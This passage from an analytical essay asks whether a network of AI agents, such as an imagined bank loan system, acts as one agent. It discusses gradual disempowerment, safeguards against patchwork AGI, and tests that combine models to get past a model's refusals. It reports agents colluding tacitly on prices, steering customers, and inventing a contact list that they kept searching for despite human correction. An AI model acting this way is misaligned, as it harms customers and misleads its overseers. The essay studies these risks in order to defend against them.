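The example assumes that each sub-agent has steady preferences and votes on them. Bostrom instead imagines advanced software agents that swap memories and skills so freely that a population of them is more like a "functional soup" than a society. He suggests that for some purposes it might then be better to distinguish agents by their final goals, which is close to Arbel and colleagues' idea of thick identity.

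### Losing control to a process

The sub-agents in the budget example at least vote for more money, but people could also lose power to a group in which no member seeks it. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to continue regardless of which agents carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

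In Critch's main example, the "Production Web", competing companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing and struggle to show harm while goods are so cheap. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

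In a second version of the story, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding faster production, whoever does it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the idea, comments that the structure of the market explains such an outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

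Critch doesn't treat these processes as agents, because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help. The two kinds of intervention he considers useful are giving every agent a strong preference against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure. Replacing or correcting a single company's AI system might achieve little, because another company could take over its role.

Competition can shift power without anyone intending it. Suppose lenders whose agents steer weak applicants towards expensive loans hold half the market, and lenders that prevent this hold the other half. The first group grows by 10% a year and the second by 5%. After 20 years the first group has about 72% of the market, even if none of its agents aimed to expand.

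Critch's stories show how such a process could work, but they don't show how likely it is. It also isn't obvious why automation and competition alone would hurt a company's owners, since a fully automated company could be as efficient as its rivals and still use its profits as its owners wished. In the stories, nobody understands the companies' true objectives, not even their boards. So although the Production Web doesn't need a group agent, it still seems to need many individual AI systems with the wrong goals.

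*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes a slower route that doesn't depend on any AI system seeking power. Companies have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had practical reasons to look after people. If AI takes over most of this work, those reasons weaken. These effects can also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker laws, which can then make it easier for the company to ignore everyone else.

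This argument depends on how far AI replaces human work, and on whether people use their votes and property to protect themselves while they still have influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a regulator who examined AI systems for a hidden common goal would miss the problem. The regulator would have to track measures such as the share of income that goes to people and the number of important decisions that still need a person's consent.

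### Patchwork AGI

Power also depends on what a group can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI.

In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It has a second agent find market news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the report. Tomašev and colleagues think businesses have good reason to build such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model may cost too much for routine work. Common rules for communication, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, make it easier for agents to find and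 hire one another. The network could gain general ability slowly as agents join, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Some members might be human experts who do narrow tasks.

The hypothesis is about what the agents can do, and it doesn't require them to share a goal. Tomašev and colleagues allow that the agents might form a group agent, as people do in a company, or might only trade with one another, as people do in a market. A patchwork could therefore be able to gain a great deal of power whether or not it is an agent.

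General ability might also be hard to notice in a network. A laboratory can test a single model for it, but there may be no clear moment when a network acquires it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also propose four layers of safeguards, which the bank could adapt to its loan system.

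| Layer | Some of the proposals | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled channels to the outside world, automatic halts, and deposits that agents forfeit for malicious or negligent acts | Pause new offers if sales of expensive loans suddenly jump |
| Baseline agent safety | Minimum standards for resisting attacks and for shutdown | Refuse any agent that the bank can't stop |
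| Monitoring and oversight | Changing indicators that agents can't see, and independent people with authority to intervene | Check loan prices in ways the agents can't anticipate |
| Regulation | Rules on liability, insurance, and limits on concentrated computing power | Require each supplier to carry insurance |

The monitoring has to be partly secret because capable agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold. A capable system could also overwhelm human reviewers with approval requests or manipulate them.

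Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, and note that the layers work best if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten and the failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if the same weakness causes every layer's failures, one in ten would get past them all. Failures could easily coincide if the agents and the software that monitors them are copies of the same model.

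Most of these safeguards work whether or not the network is a group agent, but limits on concentrated power again depend on how the regulator counts agents. Suppose a rule allows no agent or group of agents more than 10% of a market's computing power, and 20 agents hold 1% each. They break the rule only if the regulator counts them together. It could add up the holdings of agents that have the same owner, take orders from the same orchestrator or regularly pool their resources, without having to show that they share a final goal.

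### When the parts check one another

Some researchers think dividing a system among several agents makes it safer. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information and permissions. One agent might plan, another carry out the plan and a third verify the result. A company could also avoid giving any single agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once, because that combination makes data theft much easier.

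On this view, a divided system has several advantages over a single powerful model. A narrow agent is easier to understand and test. People can read the messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a large model's internal calculations. Agents can criticise one another's work, and if one fails, another may take over. Hyland and colleagues also point out that people have long experience of governing companies and markets but very little of controlling a single, highly capable machine. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, since they think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI.

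Hyland and colleagues concede that interacting agents can behave unexpectedly, and that some useful abilities, such as strategic planning, are also dangerous. An orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority could become the kind of all-powerful system the design was meant to avoid. They propose limiting what the orchestrator may do, adding independent checks and, in some settings, dividing its work among several agents.

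The budget example suggests another limit. The three sub-agents will check one another's spending plans because each prefers a different use for the money. They won't check the request for more money if they all expect to benefit from it. Dividing a system therefore protects people best where the members' interests conflict, and their interests may not conflict over seeking more resources.

Reading the agents' messages may not reveal the problem either. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating, so a monitor who looked only for secret agreements would have found none. The research studied pricing programs, not groups of language-model agents, but language-model agents that can see one another's prices have the same opportunity.

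Both papers mainly make proposals, so they don't show how often agents would stop one another from gathering resources. A bank that wanted one agent to restrain the others could at least give it a budget that stays fixed when theirs grow, and have it monitor what they acquire as well as what they say. The bank could also run the whole system with simulated money to see whether this agent ever refuses a request that would benefit all the others.

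## Whether testing the parts shows how the whole behaves

Testing the whole loan system with simulated applicants would cost the bank much more than testing its four agents separately, since each supplier could test its own product. The bank therefore needs to know what separate tests would miss.

An early experiment suggests that testing models separately can miss a great deal. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied how people might get harmful output by combining AI models that seem safe individually. The strongest models refused openly harmful requests, while weaker ones often complied but did the work badly. So a person divided each task in advance, gave the strong model only a request that looked harmless, and then had the weak model alter the result.

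One task was to write software with a deliberate security flaw. In 300 test cases, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. When Llama did both steps of the divided task, it succeeded in only 3.3% of cases, so dividing the task was not enough by itself.

These models are now old, so the 43% is weak evidence about current ones. One language model wrote the test cases and another judged the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

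Nugteren writes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the failure came solely from interaction, but this leaves out the person who planned it. If Claude had refused its part, the person might have looked for another model to help, but Llama would not have. The two models were clearly not a group agent, yet a tester would still have had to try them together to find out what people could do with them.

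### The crash of 2010

Agents can also cause harm together without anyone planning it. On 6 May 2010, a single sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs in the American stock market. According to Nugteren, the resulting crash temporarily wiped out almost a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, although no individual program malfunctioned.

Testing programs separately can miss how they behave together. Suppose three programs sell when the price has fallen by 2%, 4% and 6% respectively, and each sale lowers the price by another 2 percentage points. An outside seller then pushes the price down by 2%. If a tester runs each program alone, only the first sells, and its sale leaves the price 4% down. If all three run together, the first sale triggers the second and the second triggers the third, so the price ends up 8% down.

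Each program did what its designer intended, and none was designed to cause a crash. A regulator would still have to run the programs together to foresee a crash, because each program's sales changed the prices the others responded to.

### Six ways agents can fail together

Groups of language-model agents also fail without anyone misusing them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and flaws in a system's design did as much harm as individual models' errors. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report for the Gradient Institute describes six ways agents can fail together even when one organisation controls them all. The loan examples below and the judgements about separate tests are not theirs.

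| Failure | Example in the loan system | Could separate tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors: agents build on another's mistake | The checker reads a monthly income of $1,500 as $15,000, and the others rely on it | They could reveal the misreading, but not how far it spreads |
| Miscommunication: a message changes meaning on the way | The checker marks a file "clear", meaning legible, and the negotiator takes it to mean approved | Only if testers use the checker's real messages |
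| Monoculture: similar models share blind spots | The checker and the scorer use the same model and misjudge the same unusual payslip | Yes, if testers compare the errors |
| Conformity: agents reinforce one another's mistakes | The scorer drops a justified doubt after the other agents record that a loan is affordable | Partly, if testers show the scorer invented opinions |
| Poor theory of mind: an agent misjudges what others know or will do | The checker finds that an applicant's job is ending but doesn't tell the scorer, which can't see the contract | Rarely |
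| Mixed motives: agents' separate targets conflict | The scorer delays risky files to limit defaults, and the orchestrator marks them urgent to complete them | The instructions may reveal the conflict, but not how it will develop |

Monoculture is the clearest case in which separate tests can reveal a risk to the group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A bank that relied on one agent to catch another's mistakes could compare their separate test results to see whether they make the same ones.

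The 2026 report also describes a failure that can develop without an initial mistake. Agents that share an environment keep adapting to one another until their common facts or terms no longer match reality. The steering in the loan system looks like this kind of failure, since the agents could come to take "suitable" to mean "likely to be accepted" as the record of accepted offers grows.

Such drift can also start with an error, as it did in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the contacts. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly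 told them there was no list. A test of o3 alone might have shown that it invents things, but probably not that an empty file would convince the whole group.

Reid and colleagues describe agents as "negotiating" or "colluding", but say these words refer to patterns of behaviour and don't imply intent. None of the failures they describe requires a group agent.

### Four practices under strain

The 2026 report examines how such interactions strain four practices that organisations use to govern AI agents:

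- Attribution means finding out which agents and people caused an outcome. The log may be incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret. Sometimes there is no decisive step to find, as may be the case with the steering.
- Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts only with permission. The negotiator may not be allowed to change credit ratings, but it could ask the scorer to lower one, and the scorer might assume that somebody had approved the request.
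- Oversight means that people can follow what the agents do and step in. Reviewers at the bank may be too busy to notice bad offers. The bank could measure this by adding invented applications in which the cheaper loan is clearly right, and counting how many bad offers the reviewers catch under a normal workload.
- Evaluation means establishing whether a system is fit for its purpose, before launch and while it is in use. The bank's four agents could each pass a test and still steer applicants together.

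Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system as well as its components. The bank could start with an isolated copy in which the agents can do very little, and make the trials more realistic as it gains confidence. It could also introduce faults, such as a corrupted file or a delayed credit score, to see whether the other agents contain the problem or spread it.

But the bank can't test everything the system might meet. An applicant might use her own AI agent to negotiate, and the bank may know nothing about that agent. Nugteren accepts that nobody can test every possible partner, and suggests testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure or conflicting instructions.

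### Tracing a failure

If joint testing reveals a problem, the bank will want to know which agent to repair. Researchers study this by giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step.

In 2025 Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. They asked a model to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and tried showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the log to narrow down the error. Nugteren reports that the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Human experts also found the task hard, needing more than 30 hours to label the logs and marking between 15% and 30% of cases as uncertain.

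A model can correctly name the agent that caused a failure partly by luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given whole logs from the harder part of the Who&When dataset, named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It therefore often blamed the right agent for the wrong step.

Newer methods do better. In *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a model examines selected hand-offs and judges whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected another 220 failures with fuller records, including what each agent had received. In the results below, the tracer in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also had the correct answer to the original task, while the one in *BLADE* did not.

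| Runs and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems, Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems, Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

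Much of the progress on Who&When seems to come from better models. Given just the whole log, Guo and colleagues' model found the right step in 24.1% of the hand-built cases and 50% of the others. Chen and colleagues' results also support Srinivasan's proposal for fuller logs.

Some newer scores are much higher but need careful interpretation. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers created by inserting an error into a run, so they know where each failure began. On one group of these runs, Guo and colleagues found the right step 80.9% of the time. In a different group, Xu and Gao (2026) report in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, the inserted error was almost always in the last step that contained any written reasoning, a clue that a bank's own logs would not contain. A rule that always picked this step, regardless of what the text said, was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained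 on these runs scored at least as well, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

### When there is no single culprit

Tracing a failure also depends on what counts as the cause. Who&When defines it as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the error and didn't. Suppose the checker misreads an income and the orchestrator, whose job includes comparing it with the bank statements, doesn't notice. Even if everyone agrees about what happened, the fault lies with company B's checker under the first definition and with company A's orchestrator under the second.

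Experts disagree about which steps in a run were faulty, even when they have the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark the faulty steps in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one expert might expect a web search first, while another might accept starting with code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that scores on earlier tests were low partly because those tests accepted only one answer.

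*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and says that "an agent is sometimes the wrong causal unit". In its example, outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, a worker carries out the plan faithfully, and a checker notices the problem too late. Blaming the checker for finding the problem would be a mistake.

The steering in the loan system may have no decisive step. If the bank corrected any one of the thousands of past offers, the record would hardly change and the steering would continue. The bank could still stop the steering by changing what the negotiator records or what the orchestrator does with the record. So it may be able to repair the system even if it can't say which agent was at fault.

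### When separate tests are enough

Testing models together doesn't always reveal much more than testing them separately. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the model Mixtral on its own produced working software with the intended flaw in 25.3% of cases. With help from the three versions of Claude 3, it succeeded in between 24.3% and 31.3% of cases. Testing Mixtral alone would already have given reason to worry.

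A weakness in one agent can also explain much of what goes wrong in a group. Reid and colleagues cite a study of systems in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Testing the planner alone would have been a good way to find the main problem, though it could not have shown how rarely the other agents would correct the planner's mistakes.

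In many systems in use, agents may also have little opportunity to affect one another. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Some companies offered customers tightly controlled services in which one agent typically passed a query to another with all the original information, and often only one agent was active at a time. Such systems plausibly have fewer failures caused by agents interacting, though these findings are impressions from a selection of companies, not test results.

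In principle, testing each agent separately is enough if the tester can give it the range of inputs it will receive in use. This is feasible when information flows one way along a chain, because the tester can collect the first agent's outputs and feed them to the second. It is much harder when an agent's outputs come back to it later in a different form. The negotiator's record influences the orchestrator's suggestions, which influence the negotiator's next offers, so nobody knows in advance what inputs the negotiator will receive after three months.

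The bank could therefore test some parts separately and others together. If it stopped the document checker from reading the shared memory, so that the checker saw only applicants' documents, it could test most of the checker's work separately. It would still need to test the orchestrator and the negotiator together, along with anything else that feeds into their loop.

### What would also point to a goal

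The loop is enough reason to test these agents together, whether or not they form a group agent. The bank would need a different kind of evidence to attribute a goal to the group.

Persistence is some evidence that a group is one agent, but its members' separate aims may also explain it. In the AI Village, the agents kept looking for the contact list, and Claude Opus tried a new route to it, attempting to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent was trying to find the list, so their separate aims explain the search, just as in Christian List's account strikers' own aims explain a strike.

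Failed runs also give some evidence about how well groups use what their members find out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all the failed runs) no agent acted on it. A well-integrated group agent would have made better use of that evidence. But this is only weak evidence against group agency, because single agents also overlook things and the sample includes no successful runs.

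Evidence that the group is one agent would be stronger if its members made up for one another to reach a result that none of them seeks alone. During a joint test, the bank could replace the negotiator with a simple program that always offers the cheapest loan an applicant qualifies for. If the steering stopped, the loop between the negotiator and the orchestrator would be enough to explain it. But suppose the scorer began to lower ratings so that fewer people qualified for the cheap loan, and returned to its usual ratings when the bank restored the negotiator. The scorer's instructions would not explain this, whereas a model of the group as one agent selling expensive loans would predict it.

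The bank would have to repeat the trial with the same simulated applicants to check that nothing else had changed the ratings. It should also replace other members in turn. If the scorer was the only member that ever compensated, the bank might have found a hidden aim in company C's product rather than in the group.

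## Which mistake costs more, and for which purpose

Suppose the bank has run trials of this kind with mixed results, and its analysts put the probability that the loan system is one agent at 30%. The bank should compare how much harm each mistake would do before it decides how to treat the system. If it only wanted to be right as often as possible, it would treat the system as four separate agents for every purpose. It would then skip the joint test and accept a 30% risk of letting a group agent steer people into ruinous loans.

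| Purpose | Cost of wrongly treating the system as one agent | Cost of wrongly treating it as four |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | The bank pays for a joint test that finds nothing | Testers miss what the agents can do only together, and a dangerous system goes into service |
| Goal attribution | Engineers look for a hidden plan and overlook a simple fault, such as a bad record | Engineers repair one agent, and the other three restore the steering |
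| Accountability | The companies gain an excuse, and applicants pursue something that can't pay | Each supplier shows that its own product worked, and nobody answers for the harm |

False explanations can also be hard to correct. Brookings warns that human-like terms encourage claims about AI that nobody can test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says companies might evade blame by pointing to their AI "agent", but calls for controlled, long-term research on the effects of such language. Tomašev and colleagues mention the opposite danger, the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. Blaming the group wouldn't solve that problem, because the applicants would still need a company to pay them.

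Over-attribution could also lead to misplaced moral concern. For example, a manager might hesitate to switch off the loan system for fear of wronging it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if AI systems might be conscious, some arguments taken at face value imply that the systems' interests could outweigh those of humans. Being an agent doesn't make something conscious, so this problem arises only if people confuse agency with consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the further risk of seeing people as machine parts. If the bank thought of the employee who approves loans as a component of a large agent, it might not ask her what she had noticed.

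A less obvious risk of under-attribution is that institutions may dismiss useful reports about how AI behaves. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that institutions treat people who see human-like qualities in AI as confused, and so take their accounts as symptoms instead of testimony. They are writing about people's relationships with chatbots, but a bank could make the same mistake. If it dismissed as naive an applicant's complaint that the system kept finding new ways to sell her the same loan, it would lose evidence about how the system behaves.

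### A threshold for each purpose

Let *p* be the probability that the group is one agent, *O* the cost of over-attribution and *U* the cost of under-attribution. If the bank treats the group as one agent, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*O*. If it treats the group as several agents, its expected cost is *pU*. Treating the group as one agent is therefore cheaper when

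(1 − *p*)*O* < *pU*, which is the same as *p* > *O*/(*O* + *U*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same rule to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. In a civil case where both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. So two courts can properly reach different verdicts about the same event. O.J. Simpson, for example, was acquitted of murder but lost the civil case over the same deaths.

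*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treating a patient as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The bank's rule has the same form, with *U* in place of *B* and *O* in place of *H*.

The costs in the next table are invented, and *p* is 0.3 in every row. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *O* to *U*, so each row can use its own units.

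| Purpose | *O* | *U* | Threshold | Expected cost of treating the system as one | Expected cost of treating it as several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| Goal attribution | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Placing blame on the group | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 7.0 | 0.6 |

With these figures, the bank should test the four agents as one, but should not yet say that the group has a goal or blame the group. Missing a group agent is a serious mistake in testing because months of steering would do much more harm than an unneeded joint test. It matters less for blame because the applicants can still claim against the companies.

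The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this simple rule leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. The bank can include them by comparing each mistake with the right decision in the same circumstances. Suppose the joint test costs 1 unit and would prevent a 21-unit loss from steering. Failing to test a group agent then costs 20 units more than testing it, and the threshold is the cost of the test divided by the loss it prevents, which is 1/21, or about 0.05. If the test caught the steering only half the time, it would prevent an average loss of 10.5 units, and the threshold would rise to about 0.10, still well below 0.3.

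### How far the figures can move

When *p* is 0.3, treating the group as one agent is the better choice if *U* is more than about 2.3 times *O*. The estimated ratio of *U* to *O* is 20 for testing and 0.2 for blame, so both conclusions could hold despite large errors in the estimates. For goal attribution the ratio is 1.5, which is much closer to the threshold. If the estimates of *U* and *O* were each wrong by a factor of two, in opposite directions, the ratio would change by a factor of four. That could reverse the conclusion for goal attribution, but not for testing or blame.

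| Purpose | Original threshold | Threshold with *O* doubled and *U* halved | Threshold with *O* halved and *U* doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Goal attribution | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Placing blame on the group | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Only the verdict on goal attribution changes. It would also change if the analysts raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.45, but the other two verdicts would not.

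Using one value of *p* for all three purposes is a simplification. A group can be an agent without being fit to bear blame, as Christian List argues. If a group agent of this kind had only a one in ten chance of being fit for blame, the relevant probability would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, which strengthens the case against blaming the group. For testing, it is probably higher than 0.3, because agents can cause harm together without forming a group agent.

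The rule also requires *p* and the costs to be independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how independence can fail when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The bank could make a similar mistake if it calculated *U* as a 10% chance of losing 200 units, which gives 20, and then defined a group agent as a group that causes this loss. *p* would already include the chance of harm, so the bank would be discounting for it twice.

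### More than two options

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explicitly assumes that a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and that the doctor has only two possible actions. Doctors often have a third. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model with two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, investigates further between the two, and starts treatment at once above the upper one.

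The bank can do the same before it decides whether the group has a goal. Suppose an experiment that would settle the question costs 0.5 units. That is less than the expected cost of asserting a goal (2.8) or of assuming there is none (1.8). With these figures, the experiment is worth running whenever *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.88.

A real experiment would sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose it does so one time in five, whether or not the group is an agent. The expected cost is then 1.42: 0.5 for the experiment, 0.7 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.56 for false alarms and 0.3 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.36 for missed goals. This is still less than 1.8, so the bank should investigate before it rules out a goal.

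In safety testing, the choice between one agent and four is partly artificial because the bank can test both the parts and the whole. It can also decide on each safeguard separately. If a separate stop command costs 0.1 units and would prevent a loss of 5 if the group is an agent, it is worth installing whenever *p* is above 0.02. If withdrawing the system costs 30 units and would prevent a loss of 40, it is worth doing only when *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.3, the bank should install the command and keep the system running, and it can do so without stating how many agents it has.

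### When there is no fact to be uncertain about

All these calculations assume that the loan system either is or isn't one agent. If it is an absolute borderline case, *p* is not the probability of anything. Even if 30% of experts would call the system one agent, that would only show how they use the word. The bank can't be mistaken about a question that has no answer, so there are no mistakes to compare.

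As with precautions, the bank can avoid this problem by asking about specific abilities instead, and it can estimate the probabilities and costs in the same way. A tester can ask whether the agents steer applicants only when they work together. An engineer can ask whether the agents will find another way to steer them after a fee cap, and a court can ask whether the group could compensate an applicant.

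This makes the rule workable, but it gives up the single question the rule started with. The three probabilities could differ widely, for example 0.8 for the tester, 0.2 for the engineer and 0 for the court. Someone who believes there is one fact about agency could still treat the answers as evidence of it, but the bank would no longer need to know that fact to act.

### Whether costs should affect the finding

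Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid making moral judgements about this risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. By this reasoning, an analyst could accept weaker evidence that the loan system is one agent in a report for testers than in a report for a court.

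A common objection, developed by Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability of 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen (2021) thinks that Rudner's supporters have not refuted Jeffrey. He also defends Isaac Levi's objection that deciding how to act is different from deciding what to believe. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Steele (2012) accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument, but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

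Jeffrey's division of labour suits the bank because the tester, the engineer and the court all rely on the same analysis. Suppose the analyst thinks that missing a goal is worse than inventing one, and so raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.45. That exceeds the bank's threshold of 0.40, so the bank would assert a goal. But the threshold already allows for missed goals being worse, so the bank would have counted this twice. The court would also receive an estimate that the analyst had inflated for an engineering decision.

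Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, agrees that the harm a mistake would cause is not evidence for or against a hypothesis. It should play an indirect role, by helping to decide how much risk of error to accept. But Douglas denies that scientists can leave this decision entirely to the people who use their results, because scientists take such risks long before they have a result to report. In animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, for example, researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Reducing both kinds of error takes a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

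The bank's analyst has to make similar choices. Suppose that in 20 of 100 trials the scorer lowered its ratings very slightly after the bank replaced the negotiator. Then *p* is 0.2 if the analyst ignores these trials as noise, and 0.45 if the analyst counts them as the group making up for a lost member. The analyst should report both figures and explain the difference, because a compromise of 0.3 alone would hide that the verdict on goals depends on this choice.

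That would leave the bank's decision-makers to weigh the consequences of each mistake, while showing them where the analyst had used judgement. *Sentience and society* raises a similar concern about Birch's framework, arguing that its division of work between experts and citizens doesn't sufficiently account for the values already present in the science.

### Whose costs count

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the legal version of the rule requires people to put numbers on the costs and compare them between persons. This has proved difficult. Scholars have tried for more than half a century to base the criminal standard on decision theory, and they still disagree about how good or bad each possible trial outcome is, according to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*. The approach still has defenders, such as Günther (2026), who thinks judges should minimise expected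 "justice costs" (*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*).

Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of a treatment more or less weight than the harms of the disease. This is reasonable when one person bears both. In the loan system, the bank pays for the joint test and the applicants suffer if nobody runs it. Suppose the bank counts each dollar an applicant loses as ten cents of its own. It then counts the 21 units of harm from steering as 2.1, which raises the threshold for testing from 1/21 to 1/2.1, or about 0.48. At *p* = 0.3 the bank would skip the test, even though its analysts had read the evidence correctly. A regulator should therefore set the weights, or at least require the bank to publish them.

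The harm from each kind of mistake can also depend on the threshold. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* argues that the best threshold for liability depends on how it changes people's behaviour, as well as on mistakes in the case at hand. A low threshold deters more harmful conduct but also discourages some useful conduct. If courts readily blamed groups of AI agents instead of companies, suppliers would have less reason to prevent the next case of steering. The table's value of 10 for over-attribution is meant to include that future harm, so it would be too low if many suppliers responded this way.

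### Comparison with proportionate precaution

Birch allows a citizens' panel to consider a cost-benefit analysis but doesn't want the analysis to settle conflicts between values. He thinks the harms and benefits often can't be measured on a common scale, and that even a single measure of well-being would impose one contested idea of what matters. He also notes that people don't agree on precise probabilities in cases like these, and suggests that experts use standard phrases and say how confident they are.

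One scale used in the British government reserves "realistic possibility" for outcomes with a probability of at least 40%. A 30% chance that the loan system is one agent would not count as one on this scale, although Birch thinks the threshold is too strict.

Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, sees no conflict between precaution and calculation. On this view, precaution is justified because it maximises expected welfare, and people should be more cautious where the benefits of caution are large compared with its costs. The two approaches do usually agree about cheap safeguards against serious harm, such as the joint test. They can disagree in at least three situations:

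- The danger is enormous but highly speculative. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million units is an expected loss of 10, so the rule would justify spending up to 10 units to remove it. Birch would first require evidence that the danger is a realistic possibility, and enough knowledge to design a precaution.
- The gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose the system saves 9,000 applicants 50 dollars each and costs 1,000 applicants with weak credit 400 dollars each. The total gain is 450,000 dollars and the total loss 400,000, so a simple sum favours leaving the system alone. A panel could reasonably refuse to make the poorest customers pay for everyone else's savings.
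- The remaining risk is unacceptable even though reducing it is expensive. A panel could require a safeguard that costs 3 units and reduces the expected loss by only 2, because Birch's test of adequacy asks for an acceptable level of risk and not the lowest total cost.

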